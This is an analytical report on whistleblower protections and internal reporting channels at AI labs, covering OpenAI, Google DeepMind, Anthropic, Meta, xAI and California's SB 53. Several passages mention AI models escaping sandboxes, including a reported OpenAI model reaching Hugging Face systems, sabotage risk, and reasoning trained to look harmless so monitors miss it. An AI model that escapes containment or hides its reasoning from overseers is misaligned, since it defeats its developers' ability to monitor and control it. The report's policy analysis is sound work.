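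The letter came with few specific allegations. Kokotajlo made only one, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later acknowledged to *The New York Times* that it had run small trials of an early version in India before a joint safety board had reviewed them.

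Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might explain why the letter's allegations seemed so thin. That is plausible, since confidentiality terms still covered much of what they knew even after OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism. But people with nothing more to reveal would have written a similar letter, so the thin allegations are only weak evidence of whether the signatories knew more. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record.

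### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that anonymous whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required employees to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. They also said the agreements banned criticism of the company, with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.

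These allegations concern what staff may tell a regulator, a narrower issue than public criticism, and the law on it is clearer. An SEC rule forbids anyone to hinder a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

The SEC has punished companies for similar terms. In September 2023, it fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million, partly because the firm made departing staff declare, before they could collect deferred pay, that they had not complained to any government agency. That month it also fined Monolith Resources, a privately owned energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made employees give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI's private ownership would therefore not have exempted it from the rule.

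OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. No SEC penalty or settlement over the agreements seems to have become public. The agency usually keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it cleared OpenAI, dropped the matter or never opened a case.

### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

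In October 2026, staff at Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, found that they might be under a similar ban. On 21 October, research engineer Sofia Liguori told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries, and that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned earlier that month over military work, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said that it banned all criticism forever and made no exception for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

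Liguori's interview prompted other UK staff to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October, a Google executive told them that it would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November, a spokesperson said Google had changed the terms for new hires.

| Group | Position in early November 2026 |
|---|---|
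| People who leave | Google says it will not enforce the clause |
| New hires | No ban on criticism after they leave, but the ban during employment stays |
| Existing staff | Contracts unchanged |

Existing staff also asked Google to remove the clause from their contracts, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. An executive's assurance is worth less to them than a contract change, because a later executive might take a different view. Google did not say in its statement whether it would amend existing agreements. UK law already voids such a clause where it would stop a protected disclosure, but an employee unsure whether her warning qualifies may still stay silent. One employee told *The Washington Post* that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose must be to intimidate people.

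Kirsch says that he raised the clause with Google in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing changed. Google announced changes within two weeks of him and Liguori going public. This timing suggests that publicity, rather than the internal report, prompted the changes. But Google said only that it had updated its terms "recently", so it may have begun the change before the interviews appeared.

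The clause may have silenced fewer people than its wording suggests. Some employees learned about it only when they checked their contracts after Liguori's interview, so it could not have kept them quiet before then. Press reports also describe no threat to vested shares, the main reason to fear OpenAI's version. Liguori and Kirsch both spoke out despite the ban, but they had already resigned. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation and damage to their careers, and the two current employees who spoke to *The Washington Post* did so anonymously.

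Most of what the two researchers objected to was public. Google announced its classified contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, and about 600 employees signed a petition against such work that month, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Liguori was mainly concerned with decisions made openly about military use, and HR NEWS' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that she thought attention to "rogue" AI distracted from them. Kirsch's complaint was closer to a warning about hidden risk. He argued that Google had little ability to track how its models were used once the military had them, which outsiders cannot easily check. Google said that it has dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation, and that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles.

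Punishing critics can also spread their message. Liguori says she first learned of Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, when the company fired US employees who had protested against it in 2024. She later joined the campaign against the contract.

### Dismissals with two explanations

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. In a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the real cause was a memo in which he called the company's security against foreign spies badly inadequate. He had shared the memo with some board members, and human resources then gave him a warning.

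Aschenbrenner said the document he shared with outsiders was a set of ideas about future safety measures. He said he had checked it for sensitive material before sending it to three researchers for comment, and that this was normal practice at OpenAI. He also said that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. The company told *The New York Times* that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure.

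Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have believed that he had broken its rules and also punished him more harshly because the memo had annoyed people. The "contributing factor" test in Sarbanes-Oxley cases would cover such mixed motives, but it applies only when the law protects the report. A warning about spies stealing trade secrets is not obviously a report of securities fraud.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex and that her departure had nothing to do with her objections. She denies discriminating against him. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to protect AI staff, concede that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case.

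Google DeepMind and a former engineer disagree about whether he was dismissed. He had handed out flyers in the London offices opposing Google's work for the Israeli government, emailed colleagues about the company's weapons policy and urged them to join a union. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, he says that Google dismissed him after meetings with a manager and then claimed that he had resigned. He has brought a legal claim in the UK, arguing that the emails and flyers were whistleblowing. Google DeepMind disputes his account.

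Timing is usually the main public evidence in such cases, but as with the Wells Fargo callers, it is weak evidence without a base rate. Suppose 100 people at an AI company raise a serious concern in one year. The company dismisses 3% of all staff each year for ordinary reasons and also dismisses two of the 100 in retaliation. Five of the 100 lose their jobs, and a journalist who hears about one of them has a 40% chance of having found a case of retaliation. Even the full list of dismissals wouldn't settle whether the company retaliates, because chance alone would produce five or more ordinary dismissals among 100 people about 18% of the time.

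The personnel file could help to separate the explanations. For the OpenAI executive, the relevant facts are when the discrimination complaint arrived, who decided to dismiss her, whether they knew about her objections, and how the company had treated other managers who faced similar complaints. OpenAI holds nearly all of that evidence, and privacy law and the risk of a lawsuit discourage any employer from publishing it. The press is also more likely to cover a dismissal when the person was a known critic, so the cases outsiders hear about are not a fair sample of all dismissals.

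A dismissal can reduce reporting even if the company had a good reason for it. Colleagues may know only that a critic lost her job shortly after objecting. If they assume the company retaliated, they may stay silent about the next problem.

### Stock options and silence

Equity can also discourage reporting even when no contract clause restricts it. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found that companies granted rank-and-file employees more stock options while misreporting their accounts. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

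A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If an employee can buy at $50 and the share trades at $60, she would gain $10 by using the option. If news of a fraud then cuts the share price by 20%, to $48, the option is worth nothing unless the price recovers. Exposing the fraud could therefore wipe out this part of her pay and her colleagues' pay, and they may blame her for it.

The study fits the idea that companies used options to buy silence, but it doesn't prove that they intended to. A company with inflated accounts usually has an inflated share price, which makes options look generous to staff and lets the company pay them less in cash. Such a company might grant more options without considering whistleblowers at all. Options might also reduce complaints by making people more loyal or less likely to leave. The effect on reporting could be the same whatever the motive.

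Staff at AI companies have a similar interest in the company's value, and many have far more money at stake than the ordinary employees in the study. But OpenAI's old exit agreement could cost former staff much more than a fall in price would. If a former employee has $2 million in vested units and her criticism lowers the company's value by 5%, she loses $100,000. Under the agreement, she could have lost the whole $2 million even if her criticism had no effect on the company's value.

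A report about AI safety is also less likely than a report of fraud to lower the company's value. Accounting fraud inflates the share price, so exposing it should bring the price down. Investors may not care much about a warning that a model is dangerous, particularly if the danger falls on other people. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $86 billion in early 2024 to $157 billion that October, despite the scandal over its exit agreements and the open letter. An employee who saw this would have had less reason to think that speaking out would cost her colleagues money, though she might still fear what OpenAI could do to her own units.

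Large grants of equity don't suggest that an AI company is hiding something, because nearly all of its competitors pay staff in the same way. Whether employees can sell their equity matters more. Someone who has sold her vested units can afford to lose her job, and the company has no vested equity left to take back from her. Google pays its staff partly in listed shares, which they can normally sell once they vest. Staff at a private company have a reason not to anger whoever decides who may take part in the next sale.

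## The reporting channels that AI labs run

OpenAI became the first large AI lab to publish its internal reporting policy in October 2024, five months after Vox exposed its exit agreements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in December 2025 with a policy that covers only breaches of its own safety commitments. By June 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published only short descriptions of their policies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades the companies twice a year.

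All five companies promise not to retaliate, and none publishes regular figures on how staff use its channels.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public document | Full policy | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Summary in Google's code of conduct | Summary in Meta's code of conduct | A general statement |
| Who can report | Staff, contractors and others who provide services | Employees, board members and apparently research partners | Employees and extended workforce | All Meta personnel | Employees |
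| Subjects | Misconduct and AI safety | Breaches of the framework; an internal policy covers the rest | Breaches of the code and, by its own account, AI safety | Breaches of the code and, by its own account, AI safety | Not public in detail |
| Who reviews a safety report | Compliance team | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not public | Governance staff and two AI executives (planned) | Not public |
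| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Not clear | Yes, by its own account | Not clear |

### OpenAI's two procedures

In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one that divides reports into two kinds (OpenAI, 2026). Misconduct means a breach of the law or company policy, such as fraud, harassment or retaliation. An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule.

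OpenAI investigates misconduct reports and aims to acknowledge each one within two business days. It checks the investigators for conflicts of interest, gathers documents and interviews the people involved. It normally updates the reporter within 30 days. In cases such as harassment or retaliation, it may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

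When someone raises an AI safety concern at OpenAI, the compliance team and relevant experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can conclude that the company has already made a proper business decision, or refer the matter to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation and that some employees won't be fully satisfied with the result.

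A good argument for the split is that most disputes about model safety are about judgment, and staff might speak less freely in meetings if any disagreement could lead to an investigation of a colleague. But the line between the two procedures is awkward. OpenAI counts intentional breaches of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs its most dangerous model capabilities, as an example of a safety concern. A team that skipped a required test by accident would apparently face a review but no formal fact-finding, although the missing test might matter just as much as one skipped on purpose.

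The policy would also make a count of reports harder to interpret. OpenAI classes media leaks as misconduct, so staff can use the same anonymous Integrity Line to report a dangerous model or to report a colleague for leaking to the press. A rise in the total could come from either.

The policy applies to people who work for OpenAI or provide services to it, and only the appendix for the European Union adds former employees. When the Future of Life Institute asked whom the policy protects from retaliation, OpenAI selected every group on the list except former employees, whom its old exit agreements had silenced.

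Staff can go to a regulator, a legislature or the police without telling OpenAI first. It is less clear whether they are protected if they go to journalists. When the institute asked a question that mentioned regulators, journalists and civil-society groups, OpenAI answered that it fully protects external disclosures, but its added note referred only to government agencies. The policy mentions protection for going to the media only in its EU appendix, where the protection applies in limited circumstances. In a post about the policy, OpenAI (2026) says that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, though staff keep their right to make protected disclosures.

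### Anthropic's channel and the one known figure

Anthropic's public whistleblowing policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, describes the process in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff can report anonymously through a tool run by NAVEX, the hotline company behind the benchmark. Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer.

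Anthropic has a separate, unpublished internal policy for breaches of the law and of other company rules. It also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions. An update posted in March 2026 added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help employees who are uneasy but don't want to accuse anyone.

The weak point is that reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps to run the safety policy. A report that the company has broken the policy may therefore also be a criticism of the officer's work. The expert panel at Boeing objected to a similar overlap. The route to the president helps only if the reporter realises that the officer is involved.

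A channel for reporting breaches of a safety policy also depends on what the policy says at the time. The Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for retreating from its commitment to pause development in the version of its policy that took effect in early 2026, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges. When a company loosens a rule, conduct that staff could have reported as a breach may no longer count as one, so the number of reported breaches could fall even if nobody behaves differently. Anthropic told the institute that its reporting arrangements also cover credible safety concerns that don't involve a breach of a specific policy, but the public document covers only breaches.

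Anthropic has disclosed one fact about how staff use its channel. It had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks or the measures against them, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, was reviewing Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work or escape its control.

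The same review gives a reason not to read much into that zero. METR had asked whether Anthropic's training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Such pressure could teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless, which would make it harder to monitor. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that its answer might be wrong and revised parts of its risk report.

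This may not have broken any rule. The share witnessed in the reporting equation was probably close to zero, so even a perfectly trusted channel would have received no reports. A question from outside exposed the problem. METR also advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents, so that statements about finding none would be more convincing.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In its code of conduct, Google tells staff where they can raise concerns and promises not to retaliate. It gave more detail in a survey to the Future of Life Institute, which awarded it 9 out of 10 points for stating explicitly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. But according to Andreas Kirsch, the lifetime ban on criticism in DeepMind contracts made no exception even for protected disclosures.

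These two facts are compatible, because a company can promise in one document not to use a clause that remains in a contract. But an employee who signed the contract may never have seen the promise.

Only Meta's personnel can see its full whistleblower policy. The company told the institute that the policy already covers breaches of its AI safety framework, and that it was still developing procedures for reporting those breaches and catastrophic risks. Under the planned procedures, reports would go to an internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. This may not reassure an employee who thinks the chief AI officer is pushing a launch too fast.

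Meta has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Her book isn't an AI safety report, but the ruling may discourage other Meta employees from speaking out.

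xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it kept its policy private because it "only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason, since a policy that protects only a company's own people can still be public. In the next survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) again recorded a non-public policy, and xAI did not answer the 2026 survey. In July 2025, insiders gave *Business Insider* documents about a project that had asked more than 200 xAI staff to record their faces and conversations to train the company's Grok model. Outsiders can't tell whether those people had tried an internal channel first.

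### What outside assessments measure

The Future of Life Institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, drawn mostly from an international standard, business guidelines and EU law. It then averaged the scores within five groups of items.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
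| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The order of the top three means little. Google's score, for instance, relies mainly on the company's own survey answers, which outsiders can't check. The institute also gave zero wherever it found no information, so a zero can mean a missing safeguard or an undisclosed one.

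At least one score looks wrong. OpenAI received zero for anonymous reporting with two-way communication, but according to its policy, the company can use the Integrity Line to talk to reporters who remain anonymous. A score of 10 on that item would raise OpenAI's overall result from 5.4 to about 5.6, almost level with Anthropic's.

The zeros that all five companies share are more useful. None received any points for measuring outcomes such as retaliation and reporter satisfaction, for independent certification, or for watching for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation. Since retaliation often goes on for a year or more, OpenAI's check after 30 to 45 days could catch the early acts but would miss a bad review nine months later. (It defines retaliation to exclude honest feedback and performance management, so it might not count the review anyway.)

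The institute also judged each company's culture. It treated a low number of leaks as a sign that managers deal with problems internally, but that is as ambiguous as a low number of reports.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. AIWI judged that it wholly or partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made on the previous version, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI still found no appeal process, no promise to report regularly to the board on the channel, and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. It reviewed only the written policy, and acknowledged that OpenAI might do some of these things without writing them down.

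Since July 2025, AIWI has led a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and then data on how well those policies work. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that such publication is common elsewhere. A 2024 study of 70 companies in the Netherlands found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

AIWI also quotes AI company insiders, one of whom expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using official channels. Another found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI doesn't say how many people it heard from, and those who talk to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually distrustful, so we can't tell from the quotes how common these views are. But they describe a risk that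 the policies don't address, that an employee may reveal she is considering a report by finding out how to make one.

AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before reporting internally. In the figures it cites from the SEC's whistleblower programme, 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally, and 75% of successful whistleblowers had also done so. The two figures probably describe different populations, but if they described the same one, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't. A higher risk is plausible, since a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

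### Eighty-three reports and none about a model

Suppose a lab with 5,000 employees receives 1.65 reports per 100 staff, the median in NAVEX's latest benchmark. That is about 83 a year. If its reports have the same mix as those of the listed companies that Stubben and Welch studied, they would break down like this:

| Subject | Expected reports a year |
|---|---|
| Personnel matters | 45 |
| Business integrity | 13 |
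| Misuse of company assets | 10 |
| Workplace safety | 7 |
| Accounting and finance | Fewer than 1 |
| No category | 7 |

Larger organisations tend to receive around one report per 100 staff, which would give this lab only about 50. The board would see a normal total, yet there might be no reports about model safety, which has no category on the list.

The total would also barely change if staff became much more willing to report model safety problems. Suppose they notice 10 serious problems with models in a year and have a 10% chance of reporting each one through the formal channel. The lab can expect one such report, and has a 35% chance of receiving none. If trust improves and the probability rises to 30%, it can expect three. The total would rise from about 84 to 86, while chance alone could easily move it by nine in either direction.

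The lab would have to count model-safety reports separately to notice the improvement. OpenAI could do this without changing its procedures, because its policy already separates them. Publishing such small numbers every year might expose a reporter, but a total for several years would carry less risk.

A separate count would still miss most concerns. OpenAI tells staff that safety concerns are often best raised in ordinary research and launch discussions, which is sensible because the people there understand the details. So a lab could have an excellent safety culture and an almost empty hotline. To distinguish it from a lab where staff are afraid to speak up, an observer would need to know how often staff object in launch reviews and what happens when they do.

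### Where the older evidence fits badly

A danger that an employee reports may be legal, as the signatories of the 2024 open letter pointed out. Agencies ruled on the complaints in the unemployment benefit studies, but usually no agency will rule on an engineer's warning about a risky but lawful launch. A review like OpenAI's for safety concerns doesn't set out to decide whether the engineer was right either, so a substantiation rate for such warnings has no clear meaning.

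Experts also disagree about what is dangerous. METR had the unredacted sabotage report, Anthropic's internal review of it and answers from staff. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but its final review listed three significant and nine minor disagreements, down from six and 17 in an earlier version. One was about whether the model could pursue a harmful aim without revealing it in its written reasoning. If specialists with the same documents can't agree on that, it will often be unclear whether a single employee's warning is right. The number of reports may also rise because a new model is controversial, even if nobody has behaved badly.

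Anonymity may offer little protection when few people know the relevant fact. If eight people saw a worrying test result and one of them reports it anonymously, a manager has a one-in-eight chance of guessing who it was. If she remembers that two of them objected in a meeting, her chance may be closer to one in two. OpenAI says it can't obtain the technical data that would identify an anonymous user of its Integrity Line, but the content of a report can still give the person away. The experts whom the compliance team consults may also be among the eight. Garbling answers, as was done with garment workers, wouldn't solve this, because it protects large numbers of people answering the same yes-or-no question, and a warning about a test has to describe the test.

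Labs also watch their staff closely because they fear leaks and espionage. A company that logs access to documents may be able to see who opened those quoted in a report. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes using unapproved communication channels and taking documents outside its systems, with an exception for legally protected taking of documents. An employee who wants to keep evidence of a danger has to be confident that the exception covers her.

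Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI staff work "at will", so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that they could lose lucrative future payouts. Those who are dismissed would have few similar employers to turn to, because only a handful of companies train models like OpenAI's. Many of the whistleblowers Dey and colleagues traced ended up in a different industry, and a safety researcher who had to do the same could lose access to the models she wanted to make safer.

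### Loyalty to the lab and loyalty to its purpose

Many people join AI labs because they believe in the company's stated purpose, and psychologists have studied how such commitments affect whistleblowing. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (2013), Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young asked people to describe a time when they had reported wrongdoing or had kept quiet about it. People wrote more about fairness when describing a time they had reported, and more about loyalty when describing a time they had kept quiet. In other studies in the paper, people were more willing to report if they valued fairness more relative to loyalty, or if the researchers had first asked them to write about the importance of fairness rather than loyalty.

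The last result is the most informative because the researchers assigned each person's writing topic. But it mostly concerns what people said they would do, and nobody in these studies risked a career or several million dollars in equity.

*The psychology of whistleblowing*, a 2015 review by Dungan, Waytz and Young, argues that organisations can weaken the conflict between loyalty and reporting by treating constructive dissent as a service to the group. OpenAI tries something like this when it calls raising safety concerns a core part of its mission. An employee who accepts that can report a problem out of loyalty.

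Belief in the mission can also keep people quiet. An employee who thinks her lab is more careful than its rivals may fear that a scandal would help a less careful lab take the lead, and so see her silence as serving safety. A colleague who believes in the same mission but thinks the lab has abandoned it has a strong reason to speak up. Outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger from a lab's sense of purpose alone, and the balance may change quickly after a disputed launch.

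### What carries over

Much of the misconduct at an AI lab will be ordinary, such as harassing colleagues, falsifying expenses or misleading investors, and the evidence from other companies should apply to it fairly directly. The reporting equation also applies to model safety, as long as the people using it define what counts as an incident.

Strong demand for AI engineers should also make them freer to speak than most workers. An example with invented figures applies Dahl and Knepper's reasoning about harassment charges. Suppose an engineer earns $10,000 a week, has a 40% chance of losing her job if she reports a problem, and would then have a 90% chance of finding another at the same pay. If her search fails, she receives California's maximum unemployment benefit of $450 a week. Her expected loss is $382 a week, or about 4% of her pay, compared with about 9% for the worker earning $1,000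 a week in the earlier example.

Equity can reverse this. If dismissal would also cost the engineer $1 million in unvested units, the same 40% chance adds an expected loss of $400,000, equal to 20 years of those weekly losses. A new employer might replace some of the units, but the comparison still suggests that newer staff with large unvested grants are the most likely to stay quiet.

People who can easily find other work may also leave instead of reporting. Each resignation removes a witness, and internal reports can fall because the most worried employees have gone. A board that sees few safety reports should therefore also look at how many safety staff have left and what they said when they left. Exit interviews may be more candid than hotline reports, provided the company hasn't made departing employees' equity depend on what they say.

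### Disagreements that a channel is not built to settle

Some departures in 2026 followed decisions that the companies had made openly. Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind over military work that was largely public, so Google would have learned nothing new about her objection from a better hotline. Kirsch's formal disclosure about the lifetime clause is more worrying for anyone assessing the channel, because it concerned a specific contract term that Google could have corrected.

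Disputes over how fast to develop AI are even harder for an internal channel to resolve. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they favoured having the option to slow or pause development, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries also stopped, under terms all could verify. Neither defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide. An employee who believes it is time to pause can't point to a rule her company is breaking. Under OpenAI's procedure, the compliance team could review her concern, find that the right leaders had considered the question, and close the case. She could then accept the decision, resign or take her argument to the public.

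## Whistleblower laws written for AI company staff

An employee whose lab has closed the case on her concern can still take it to the authorities, but US law usually protects her only if she is reporting that somebody broke a rule. Sarbanes-Oxley covers fraud at listed companies, and California's general whistleblower law covers any legal violation, but neither protects someone warning about a danger that is still lawful. Legislators have started to write rules for that situation.

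A hypothetical example makes these laws easier to compare. An engineer at a large AI lab is testing a new model in a sandbox, an isolated computer system meant to contain it. She finds a weakness in the sandbox and believes the model could use it to escape. The model hasn't done so, nobody has been harmed, and as far as she knows the lab has broken no law.

In July 2026 an OpenAI model in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and told the government.

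### Which staff SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

Outsiders can't always tell which companies those are, because labs seldom publish how much computing power they use. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one.

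The law gives its new protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), causing death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
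- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The engineer almost certainly qualifies if her job is to find out whether models can escape, but it's less clear whether she does if she maintains the sandbox software and noticed the weakness by chance. LawAI thinks a broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide between them.

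A frontier developer must either display a notice of whistleblower rights at work or send one to each covered employee every year and have them acknowledge it. If a lab sends individual notices, an engineer who never gets one can guess that the lab doesn't consider her covered.

California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report any breach of SB 53. Neither law protects contractors, whom LawAI notes AI companies often use for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). If the person who found the hole in the sandbox worked for an outside testing firm, California would not protect her, although a court might treat a full-time, long-term contractor as an employee.

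### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports that the developer has broken the law's rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. In both cases she needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she doesn't have to be right.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

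The engineer's worry fits the last of these behaviours, and perhaps the cyberattack too. The amount of harm is her problem. She may be sure that the model could get out and have no idea what it would do next. The model that reached Hugging Face's systems had escaped its developer's control, but an employee who foresaw only that much could not have pointed to 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. (A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the billion.)

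The threshold concerns the size of the harm, not its likelihood. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing 5,000 deaths and another has a 90% chance of causing 40. The first would cause 50 deaths on average and the second 36. A warning about the first could qualify, but a warning about the second could not, even though that model would very likely kill people. The law also doesn't specify how likely a risk must be to count as "material", so an engineer can't be sure that 1% is enough.

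LawAI expects this uncertainty to discourage people from reporting. It also points out that hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents wouldn't meet the test, nor would a cyberattack that a person directed the model to carry out.

The engineer may do better to look at what the lab has promised. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its controls. If the lab promises in its framework that staff will check the sandbox before each test, and they skip the check, the lab has broken state law. Any employee can report that to a government agency without estimating how many people might die.

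The company writes the framework itself, and if its promises are vague, staff have little to report through this route. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see the change.

A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anything has happened, and she doesn't have to prove that her prediction is accurate. This protection is broader than the San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit news outlet, described. It reported that staff are protected only once a safety problem has injured or killed someone, or if they predict a catastrophe. Three of the law's four types of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but the list helps define which employees qualify, not what they may report.

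### Whom she can tell and what she hears back

A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The new protection does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public, even if the danger is imminent. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

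Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Each month, the company has to tell the reporter how its investigation is going and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it has to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

The rule on directors addresses a failure at Wells Fargo, where the audit committee received hotline figures that mixed sales cases with embezzlement and expense fraud. The monthly updates could make reporting seem less futile. But most anonymous reporters in NAVEX's benchmark never returned to the system, so many may never read the updates.

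The law requires the process to be "reasonable" but doesn't define the word. LawAI notes that a company could have the channel run by its own lawyers, or by an executive whom someone might want to report. Nothing forbids the company from trying to identify the reporter, and a lab may have few covered employees.

An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause to believe it. Suppose the engineer misreads a log file and honestly reports an escape route that a careful colleague would have quickly ruled out. If her manager works out who sent the report and dismisses her, she may have no claim under the law, even though she used the channel properly.

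LawAI argues that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on an employee's report of a risk when nobody has broken the law, and no federal agency has established authority over such risks. California's Office of Emergency Services receives AI companies' incident reports but has no clear power to make the companies change anything. SB 53 therefore does more to address employees' fear of reporting than their suspicion that nobody will act.

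### What she could win

SB 53 uses the same two-step test as Sarbanes-Oxley. Once an employee shows that her report was a contributing factor in the retaliation, the burden of proof shifts to the lab. If she wins, the court can order the lab to pay her legal fees.

The engineer can also ask a court for a temporary order at the start of the case. The judge must consider how the lab's conduct might discourage her colleagues from reporting, and should grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke the law. An appeal does not suspend the order. The order could matter more than the eventual verdict because it could return her to her job and her work on the model, and let her reach her next vesting date, while the case continues. Trevor Murray had won no money from UBS more than 13 years after it dismissed him.

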